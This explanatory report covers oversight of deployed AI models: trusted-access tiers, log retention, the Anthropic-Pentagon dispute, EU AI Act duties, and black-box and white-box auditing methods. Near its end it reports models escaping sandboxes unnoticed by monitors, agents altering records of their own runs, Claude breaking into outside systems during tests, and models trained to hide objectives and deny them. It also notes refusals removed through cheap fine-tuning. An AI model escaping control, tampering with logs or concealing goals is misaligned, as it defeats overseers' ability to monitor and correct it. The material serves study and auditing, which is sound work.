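| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks that test an organization's defenses | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | The same for critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Up to 25 | None |

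Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, with a government-issued photo ID and possibly a live selfie. The bank's security team would probably apply for the same tier, since running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify an organization for Specialized Access. Some requests are forbidden in every tier, including those for help with extortion or the mass destruction of data.

Approval gives the customer a small share of control over the filters. On business plans, the bank's administrator uses roles or separate workspaces to decide which employees get the relaxed version. If an organization using Anthropic's developer console exceeds the user limit for its tier, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number of users is back within the limit. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

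Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. An earlier version of the page, from October, listed reasons for turning an organization down, including the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. Anthropic also takes more care with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A foreign bank could therefore meet every technical requirement and still be denied access because of the country it operates in.

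Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a parallel program for biology, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which the company developed with the US government. Approved researchers get Mythos with filters designed for professional research, and the other safeguards stay on. The first participants had joined by September 2026.

OpenAI varies both filters and model training by customer. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes giving verified defenders GPT-5.5 with filters that refuse less. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to be more permissive about security work, though not to be much more capable. In OpenAI's example, the default product refuses to write a demonstration of a published vulnerability. The version for verified defenders writes it but declines to run it against a live target, which GPT-5.5-Cyber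 will do.

Since OpenAI hosts both models, it can cut off a customer as easily as Anthropic can. But it has to train and test a second set of weights, while Anthropic only has to change which filters apply. If GPT-5.5-Cyber were stolen, the copy would keep its permissive training. Stolen copies of Fable's and Mythos's weights would be identical, because the filters are not part of either.

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* help page limits access to approved internal users and forbids customers to resell that access or build it into their own products. A purchase or contract doesn't guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Anthropic is slightly more flexible because it accepts separate applications from security firms that want to use Claude on their clients' behalf.

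Both programs depend on the verified organization to behave well and protect its accounts. A criminal who steals an approved employee's login also gets the weaker filters, so both companies require phishing-resistant logins for their more permissive levels. This risk also gives the companies a reason to keep records of what verified customers do.

### Who can read the logs

Anthropic deletes conversations with Fable and Mythos models after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that by default no Anthropic staff can read the stored conversations. Automated systems examine them, and a small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after it has been flagged. Every such access is recorded in a log that reviewers can't alter.

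This is a problem for a bank whose rules restrict who may see its customers' information. In response, Anthropic announced a different arrangement in *Anthropic's Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The bank stores the conversations in its own cloud account and can encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic's automated monitoring still analyzes a rolling window of the traffic and sends flags to the bank, whose staff decide what to do about them.

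| Arrangement | Where the conversations are kept | Who can read them later |
|---|---|---|
| Standard access to Fable or Mythos | By Anthropic, or in Amazon's or Google's cloud when the customer uses their platforms | Anthropic's automated systems, and its approved reviewers in limited cases |
| Zero data retention, a temporary exemption | Anthropic keeps no copy for monitoring | Nobody at Anthropic |
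| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | In the customer's cloud account | The customer's staff and Anthropic's automated monitoring |
| Downloaded weights | Wherever the organization running them chooses | Anyone that organization allows |

According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, a customer must opt in separately to its own storage, its own keys and fully automated review. A bank that chose only the storage might wrongly assume that no one at Anthropic could review its conversations.

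In all its arrangements, Anthropic keeps control of the filters that act during a conversation. The bank holds the logs, but it cannot loosen the filters.

Customer-held logs work well against an outsider who has stolen an employee's login, because the customer wants to catch that person as much as Anthropic does. They work less well if the customer itself is misusing the model, because the warning goes to the organization responsible for the misuse. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what would happen if a customer ignored a serious warning.

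Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the fall of 2026, and it was not yet generally available in early December. Until it is, eligible customers can use Fable without any retention, although Anthropic can withdraw that exemption. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

### The dispute with the Department of War

The US Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic developed the models but didn't run the service. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that once Anthropic had supplied the model to the Department or a contractor, it couldn't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. One safeguard scored prompts for risk, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see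 the scores.

Anthropic therefore relied on the model's training and on a usage policy. The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It was only a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it.

In the fall of 2025, the Department of War demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives the chief executive's reasons. He considered current models too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human, and he argued that the law on surveillance had fallen behind. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant,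 and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth responded that Anthropic's concerns were understandable but that other suppliers would never hold "veto power" over the Department. He gave the company three days to agree. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk.

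A Department of War memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behavior during military operations, and warned that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Michael later said Anthropic had expected the Department to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception to the usage policy. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, denied that the company wanted any part in operational decisions.

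On August 27 the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found the designation unlawful. No one rebutted Anthropic's evidence that it couldn't access a deployed model. To change the model's behavior, Anthropic would have had to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Department would have tested before approving it.

By then the government had turned to the concern that Anthropic might secretly alter a model's behavior before delivering it. This makes more technical sense, because a developer could train harmful behavior into the weights that appears only in situations the tests don't cover. But the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the court saw no reason to believe the company would sabotage its product.

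Critics of the ruling still object to a supplier setting conditions on lawful military use. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that the court gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty such conditions create. A commander may hesitate to rely on a system if its contract is ambiguous, even when the supplier can't switch it off.

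The legal outcome was still mixed in late August. MeriTalk reported that a federal appeals court in Washington had declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions during a related case. The California ruling doesn't require the Department to use Claude. Michael had said in June that the move to other suppliers was about two-thirds complete.

### OpenAI's agreement with the same department

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department on the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it will provide its models only through the cloud, run the safeguards itself and update the filters. Its staff with security clearances will also take part. OpenAI claims "full discretion over our safety stack", the whole set of safeguards around the model.

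The contract permits use for all lawful purposes. It prohibits the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to these rules as they stood at signing, so later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. On March 2 the parties added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses purchased personal data, the case Amodei had raised.

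| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the safeguards | Not Anthropic, once it has supplied the model | OpenAI |
| Can the developer change them during use? | No | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| What the developer can see | No prompts or risk scores | Enough to verify its limits, according to OpenAI |
| Limits on lawful use | Two prohibitions in the usage policy | Limits written into the contract, many tied to existing law |

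OpenAI argued that its limits were more enforceable because other developers had relied mainly on usage policies. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safety layer that OpenAI and the Department had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He later apologized for the memo's tone and said it didn't reflect his considered views.

OpenAI has the better argument on technical control, since a company can block a request if it runs the filters but not if it has handed over the model. But these limits would be hard to enforce with filters. A request to match names with location records can look the same whether the people are foreign suspects or Americans, and its legality may depend on facts that aren't in the text.

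The arrangement also gives OpenAI much of the power that the Department's memo warned against Anthropic having, because OpenAI could change a filter during an operation. The contract clauses that OpenAI published don't mention filters or settle who would prevail if a filter blocked a use that the Department considered lawful.

### When a change brings legal duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally its developer, to document how the model was trained and to have a copyright policy, among other duties. A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider, but only for its modification, so it would document its own training data and not the original developer's.

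Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations when the original is a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning.

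Suppose the bank fine-tunes gpt-oss-120b on 10 million tokens of old customer chats. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use, which gives

6 × 5.1 billion × 10 million ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations

Even the lower fixed figure, about 3.3 × 10^22, is roughly 100,000 times higher. The bank would have to train on about a trillion tokens to reach it.

The computing power used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its behavior changes. Guo and colleagues removed most of one model's refusals using a very small amount of harmless data, and a company could do the same to its own copy while staying far below the computing-power threshold.

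Changing a system prompt, filter or steering vector doesn't train the model further, so it doesn't make the bank a model provider under this test. Such a change can still matter under the Act's separate rules for AI systems. If the bank puts an assistant into service under its own name, it is normally the provider of that system, whoever trained the model. It must then, among other things, make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious.

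Heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes an existing system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A bank that used a system prompt to make a general assistant score loan applicants could therefore take on these duties without changing the model's weights.

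Article 25 also covers a "substantial modification" to a system that is already high-risk. The Act defines this as a change that the original provider didn't foresee in its assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The definition doesn't depend on computing power, so removing a filter that the assessment relied on could qualify. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, so the bank should check which start date applies to its system.

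## What tests through the public interface can show

The bank's supervisor usually can't see the system prompt, filter settings or weights behind the bank's assistant, but the supervisor's staff can open the chat page, ask about gold as a customer would, and read the answer. This is a black-box test, which uses only the inputs and outputs available to an ordinary user. Because it tests the whole deployed system at once, it is a good way to measure how often the assistant breaks a rule but a poor way to find out why.

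### Counting failures

Suppose the supervisor sends 300 different requests for investment advice and the assistant declines them all. If the assistant fails on each request with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n requests is

(1 − p)^n

If a model fails 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A model with a failure rate above 1% would therefore fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. If a test of 300 trials finds no failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 1% at 95% confidence (exactly, 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%). With no failures in n trials, this limit is approximately 3/n. One failure in 300 would raise the limit to 1.6%.

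Some testers report a two-sided interval, whose upper end *Scoring What Matters* (2026) gives as 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For 300 trials that is 1.2%.

The 300 test requests are far fewer than the 20,000 requests for investment advice in the earlier example, where a 1% failure rate would mean 200 improper recommendations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives this difference in scale as a reason small tests miss failures that appear after release. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), one version of a fine-tuned model failed in 8 of 100,000 runs. A test of 300 runs would miss a failure that rare about 98% of the time. A tester would need about 37,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

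The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the supervisor sends 30 questions ten times each, the repeats show how much the answers vary by chance, but not how the model would answer other phrasings. If all 300 requests are short and in English, the 1% limit doesn't apply to a customer who brings up gold in Polish after an hour of chat. It also doesn't apply if the model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them.

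A tester can estimate the chance that the next conversation will reveal a new kind of failure. The classical method is to divide the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of conversations. If 3,000 conversations reveal six such kinds, the chance is roughly 6/3,000, or 0.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit on this chance that holds whenever the tester decides to stop. Ordinary confidence limits require the tester to fix the number of conversations in advance, so someone who keeps testing until the result looks good can't rely on them. The newer limit still applies only to conversations drawn from the same source as the test.

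### Why the answers don't reveal the cause

Suppose customers ask which payment app to use abroad, and the supervisor finds that the assistant names the bank's own app 70% of the time. The bank may have asked for this in the system prompt, the host may be steering the model, or the model may have learned the preference in training. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves that the answers alone can't show which of these is the cause.

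Let P(w) be the probability that the original model gives token w after a certain text, and let Q(w) be the probability that someone wants users to see instead. The proposition is that if P(w) is above zero wherever Q(w) is, some set of logit shifts turns P into Q exactly. The proof is to choose

s(w) = log( Q(w) / P(w) )

Adding s(w) to a token's logit multiplies its probability by exp(s(w)), before the software rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The result is

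P(w) · exp( log( Q(w) / P(w) ) ) = P(w) · Q(w) / P(w) = Q(w)

Q already adds up to 1, so the rescaling changes nothing. A second model, run without steering, could have weights that produce Q directly. Users of the two systems would receive each token with the same probability, so they couldn't tell the systems apart even from a million answers.

In the example, the next token decides which of three apps the assistant names:

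| App | Original model | Logit shift | Original model with steering | Retrained model, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's | 0.5 | +0.34 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Competitor A's | 0.3 | −0.41 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Competitor B's | 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The software can compute new shifts for every token, so the argument also applies to whole answers. Camargo expects similar overlaps between other causes, such as hidden prompts, retrieved documents and further training.

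The proof requires every wanted output to be possible already, because no finite shift can raise a probability of exactly zero. This condition is mild because the usual formula for turning logits into probabilities never gives exactly zero, though some sampling software discards unlikely tokens before choosing one.

A more serious limitation is that the shifts depend on Q, which a host would have to know for every possible text. In practice, imperfect controls leave traces. For example, DeepSeek's app showed users an answer and then deleted it, which revealed a control outside the weights. The proposition shows that a tester can't count on finding such traces. Camargo also says that the paper has no evidence that major providers secretly steer answers for political or commercial ends.

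Extra information can rule out some explanations. If the original weights are open, the supervisor can run them without the bank's software. If they give probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 where the bank's assistant gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the published weights alone don't explain the preference. The comparison wouldn't show whether the bank had added a prompt, steered the model or fine-tuned it. To find that out, the supervisor needs the configuration, the code, reliable records or attestation.

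Token probabilities from the host help tell the two systems apart only if the host reports them as they were before steering, because they will then disagree with how often each token actually appears. Probabilities reported after steering will be the same in both systems.

### Detecting a change and explaining it

Camargo separates detection, which means establishing that a system's behavior has shifted, from attribution, which means finding the component responsible. A problem with Claude Code in spring 2026 shows how far apart the two can be, even for the company that runs the system. Users complained for weeks that the coding agent had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which involved retraining the model:

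- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers.
- From March 26, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.
- On April 16, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short, which hurt the quality of the code in combination with other prompt changes.

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general and inconsistent decline. At first Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems. It identified the effect of the new instruction through an experiment that users can't do, removing lines from the system prompt and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

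The API was unaffected throughout, so a customer who ran the same tasks through Claude Code and directly through the API might have guessed that the fault was in the software around the model. Comparing two products that share weights is one of the few ways an outsider can narrow down a cause, but it works only if the outsider has good reason to believe the weights are the same.

Without knowing the cause, the supervisor can still establish that the bank's assistant gave improper advice. The cause matters for choosing the remedy, which might be a new prompt or further training.

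### Whether a host serves the model it names

A narrower question is whether a host is running the model that the bank pays for. A host that advertises a large open-weight model could save money by quantizing it heavily, or by sending some requests to a smaller one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, state the null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to disprove, as

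H₀: P_actual(y|x) = P_claimed(y|x) for all prompts x of the kind tested

where P_actual(y|x) is the probability that the host returns answer y to prompt x, and P_claimed(y|x) is the probability that the named model would give it. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the model to produce reference samples and reduces the difference between the two sets of answers to one number, the test statistic. If H₀ would rarely produce a number that extreme, the auditor rejects it. "Rarely" usually means less than 5% of the time, which is then the false-alarm rate.

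Simpler checks work badly. When Cai and colleagues asked models what they were, the models named their family or developer but almost never gave their size or precision correctly. A system prompt could also make a model claim to be a different one. Classifiers trained to tell quantized models' answers from the originals' did no better than guessing. Checking for exact matches also failed, because even when the software always chose the most probable token, hosts' answers never exactly matched local ones across 100 queries, probably due to small differences in hardware and software.

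Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare how typical the answers are. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor gets one answer from the host and 100 from the genuine model. The genuine model then goes through every answer and records how high each token stood in its own list of candidates. An answer made of unlikely tokens gets a high score. The host's answer receives a rank

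r = (reference answers with a lower score + U × reference answers with the same score) / 100

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the host is running the genuine model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The test statistic measures how far the sorted ranks r₍₁₎ to r₍ₙ₎ depart from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎ )²

For example, with four prompts, ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a value of about 0.02, while ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give about 0.61. A value above 0.45 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

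The table shows the chance of detecting a substitute, averaged over shares of substituted answers from 0% to 100%. A useless test would score 5%, the false-alarm rate.

| What the host secretly runs | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 4-bit copy | 39% | 64% | 59% |
| An 8-bit copy | 5% | 13% | 5% |
| The same weights with a hidden system prompt | 86–89% | – | 89–90% |

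The test could hardly detect 8-bit copies, although storing weights at 8 bits can already weaken refusals. It did well at detecting hidden prompts, but those prompts were jailbreaks, meant to make the models drop their restrictions, and probably changed the style of nearly every answer. A prompt that only favored the bank's payment app would leave most answers to ordinary questions unchanged, so the test might miss it.

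When Zhu and colleagues ran the genuine models on a different type of graphics processor, the test raised false alarms 6% to 9% of the time. On live services, it flagged Llama at two hosts in more than 96% of trials. This shows that the hosted versions differed from the reference copy, but the cause could be other software, other settings or a substituted model.

The cause of a flag can be trivial. An older test in the same comparison flagged one host's Mistral model in every trial because the host left out the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

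### Partial substitution

Honest hosts differ in temperature, in penalties for repeating words and in default system prompts, and they often don't document these choices. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore use a broader null hypothesis, under which the host runs the named model in any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. Their test looks for individual answers that the named model would be unlikely to write at any reasonable temperature. Each answer gets a score

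z = Σ (s_t − H_t) / √( Σ σ_t² )

Here s_t is the surprise of token t, the negative logarithm of its probability under the named model. H_t and σ_t² are the mean and variance of the surprise expected when the model itself chooses the token. Changing the temperature moves the scores of all the answers together, so the auditor picks the temperature that brings their sum closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. In most of the legitimate configurations, only a few do. The test flags a host when more than 5 to 8 of 200 answers score above 3, with the exact threshold depending on the model and the length of the answers.

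One test takes 200 requests, costs less than $0.16 in API charges and runs for two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. The researchers tried it on 26 services that offered Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B and appeared to be honest. They couldn't inspect the servers, so they judged honesty from documentation and a short technical check. The false-alarm rate did not exceed 6.9% on any service.

The detection tests mixed real answers from substitute models with answers from a genuine local copy. Each cell gives the detection rate for answers of up to 30 tokens, then for answers of up to 400.

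| Named model and substitute | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% / 94% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B, replaced by the related Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 29% / 95% | 89% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by Qwen3.6-27B from an outside host | 9% / 19% | 33% / 69% | 73% / 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform | 11% / 0% | 42% / 0% | 78% / 7% |

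Across all 16 combinations of substitute, named model and answer length, the median detection rate at 10% substitution was 99%. The exception, in the last row of the table, was the previous version of Qwen supplied by the developer's own platform. The test almost always missed it in long answers, and doubling the number of requests didn't help. The previous version is also a tempting substitute for a host to use, because customers are less likely to notice it than a model from another family.

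When Mei and colleagues used the broader null hypothesis, their adaptation of the rank-based test detected none of the 10% substitutions they tried. Zhu and colleagues had an easier task because they assumed that the auditor knows the host's settings.

Choosing the null hypothesis partly means deciding what the bank will accept. Mei and colleagues counted some quantized copies as legitimate, so a host that quantizes may pass the test. They also set aside a service that openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it 79% of the time on short answers and 99% on long ones. A bank that treated each alarm as proof of fraud would have accused this host of replacing the model, when the likely cause was the documented prompt.

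Both methods need the weights of the named model, so nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can use them on Claude or GPT-6. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's service with the developer's official API instead, which also works for closed models. It caught all 155 substitutions in its main test and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. But because it uses the official API as the standard, it can't reveal a change the developer made. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also estimates what share of requests a service reroutes, which would help a bank work out how much it had overpaid.

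A dishonest host might recognize audit requests and treat them better than others. Tests built from varied, ordinary questions are harder to recognize than a fixed benchmark, and both API-TAIL and the rank-based test can use such questions. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tried their test against a host that fully understands the method. A pass is therefore weaker evidence when the host has a strong motive to cheat.

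### How long a result lasts

A black-box result describes the system only on the day of the test. Even a perfect test of Grok on May 13, 2025 would have missed the change someone made to its prompt the next morning. The Claude Code instruction was in use for only four days. Anthropic's August update to Fable 5's biology filter made any earlier count of blocked biology questions obsolete. Camargo argues that a statement such as "Model X showed bias B" is incomplete without the date and configuration.

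Cheap monitoring can detect when a model has changed and a test should be repeated. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a service the single letter "x" and records the probabilities it reports for the first token of the answer. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages over many requests. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check would cost about $0.14 a year.

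The researchers monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Their figures work out to about one change per service each year for hosts of open-weight models, and one per service every four years for OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure. They asked four of the hosts about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so the true number of changes is unknown.

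Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, reported token probabilities. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore presents a method that needs only the text of a model's replies. It uses prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most probable first word. Suppose a small change to the weights puts one token's logit 0.01 above the other's. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises only from 50% to 50.25%. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to more than 99.99%, so a word that used to appear half the time now appears almost every time.

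Daily checks of 53 services over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. The other seven had no confirmed explanation, although a similar notice may account for two.

These monitors can miss a control that acts only on certain subjects. The letter "x" wouldn't trigger a filter for investment advice, and it wouldn't have triggered the hidden safeguard that Anthropic first built into Fable 5. The supervisor would still need to repeat the 300 questions about investments on a schedule and after every alarm from the monitor.

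Repeating a test helps identify what caused a change because it shows roughly when the change happened. If the assistant starts recommending gold between one Tuesday's test and the next, the supervisor can ask the bank and its host what they altered that week. If one of them edited the prompt, that would be good circumstantial evidence that the edit was the cause, though something else may have changed at the same time.

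A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year, so the supervisor should confirm each alarm with fresh questions before acting on it. Good results from different weeks can be added together only if the system stayed the same throughout. A year of weekly tests without a failure comes to 15,600 trials, which would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.02%. But if the bank rewrote its prompt last week, only the 300 trials since then count toward the current system, and the limit is back at 1%.

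## What inspection with access can show

A supervisor who finds that a bank's AI assistant favors the bank's payment app can't tell from the assistant's answers whether a prompt, a steering vector or the weights caused this. To find out, the supervisor can ask for access in stages, starting with documents the bank can email and ending with a signed statement generated by the machine that answered the customer.

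### Documents

The bank can provide its system prompt, its filter's written policy and its contract with the host. The developer can provide a system card, its report on a model's tests and safeguards. For a runtime control, these documents show what the company says it has set up, which is sometimes more than any amount of testing would reveal. Users couldn't detect Fable 5's original safeguard against frontier AI development, but Anthropic described it in a system card of more than 300 pages. Articles such as *Behold Mythos!* then relayed the description to people who wouldn't read the card.

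Documents about trained-in behavior give the developer's intentions and the test results it chose to report. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they relied solely on the report and that Anthropic could veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. A review like this can find gaps in the report's argument but not unfavorable results that the company left out. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

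### Logs and change records

A change record shows who altered a prompt or filter, and when. It is most useful if the server writes an entry whenever it loads a new configuration, because an edit like the one to Grok's prompt can bypass records that staff keep by hand.

The company could rewrite its records before an inspection. One protection uses a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing one comma produces a completely different result. Each log entry can include the hash of the one before:

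h_n = H(entry_n, h_{n−1})

If the bank sends the supervisor the latest hash every night, it can't alter an old entry without changing every later hash. The chain doesn't stop the bank from writing a false entry in the first place.

For trained-in behavior, logs have an advantage over tests because they record what the model did in real use, but rare failures are hard to find in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan missed some transcripts in which the model had also had internet access, and Anthropic came across those only while gathering material to share with METR, an outside organization. They contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million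 transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

What a log includes also matters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could escape from simulated sandboxes (closed environments for running software) while a monitor read their actions but not their written reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study from 凤凰网科技, gives the results for the weakest sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version without its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complex actions.

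The same article says that OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their own runs. A bank that uses an agent should therefore store the agent's logs where the agent can't write to them.

### Filters and prompts for offline testing

With a copy of the filter, the supervisor can test it directly instead of guessing from refusals what it flagged. The supervisor runs it on a set of forbidden requests and a set of harmless ones, and counts how many it flags in each. If it flags 285 of 300 forbidden requests and 50 of 10,000 harmless ones, its detection rate is 95%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points, and its false-positive rate is 0.5%, give or take about 0.14 points.

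The supervisor can also move a filter's threshold and run its old and new versions on the same texts. That would show whether Anthropic's August update made the biology filter more accurate or let more dangerous requests through. The US government's testers had access to both the old and new cybersecurity safeguards during the June suspension, so such comparisons are practical.

A supervisor can test a prompt offline by removing it. Suppose the full system names the bank's payment app 70% of the time. Without the steering vector the figure is still 70%, but without the system prompt it falls to 50%, so the prompt accounts for the extra 20 points. Controls can also interact, as the prompt changes in Claude Code did, so a careful supervisor would test every combination. Four controls that can each be on or off give 16 versions to test.

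A version of the model with all runtime controls switched off shows the behavior that training produced. Anthropic's Mythos products come close to such a version for cybersecurity. But a copy supplied for testing may differ from the one the bank runs, and good test results don't rule out an altered prompt on the live server.

### Weights and activations

Access to the weights lets an auditor run the original model without the bank's software, read its activations and train it further. This is mainly useful for investigating what training put into the model. An auditor can learn little about a runtime control from the weights, except that a behavior missing when the model runs on its own must come from somewhere else.

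Researchers test such investigations by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models and to conceal that aim. Four teams then investigated it without knowing what was wrong. The three with access to the weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. Four teams are a small sample, and the training data may have helped as much as the weights.

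Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, repeated the idea on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Half the models learned the behavior from example conversations, and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods of different strength.

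The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right, so a successful run could include up to nine wrong guesses.

| Tools given to the auditor | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, including its own system prompts | Ordinary developer access | 35.5% |
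| Chat and transcripts from an automated testing program | Ordinary developer access | 30.9% |
| Chat and many answers with a prescribed opening | Control over how an answer starts | 51.6% |
| Chat and messages the model writes in the user's role | Control over the role markers | 53.2% |
| Chat and continuations of plain text | Ability to leave out the role markers | 58.0% |
| Chat and steering toward honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

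Sheshadri and colleagues class the tools in the middle three rows as black-box because the tools don't read activations, but the bank's customers couldn't use them. Many hosts don't let even paying developers remove the role markers, so a supervisor would have to negotiate for this access. The access appears to be worth having, and a company gives away much less by granting it than by handing over the weights.

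Reading activations helped only with the easier models. The five tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behavior from documents and had weaker training against confession. They lowered it by three to four points on models with stronger training against confession. Some tools produced so much irrelevant output that the agent followed false leads. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have.

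On the hardest group, models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. No tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. These are also artificial cases in which brief training added one behavior, and such training may leave clearer traces than a tendency that develops gradually. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 might find more, but for now, an audit that finds nothing is only modest evidence that a model has no hidden tendency.

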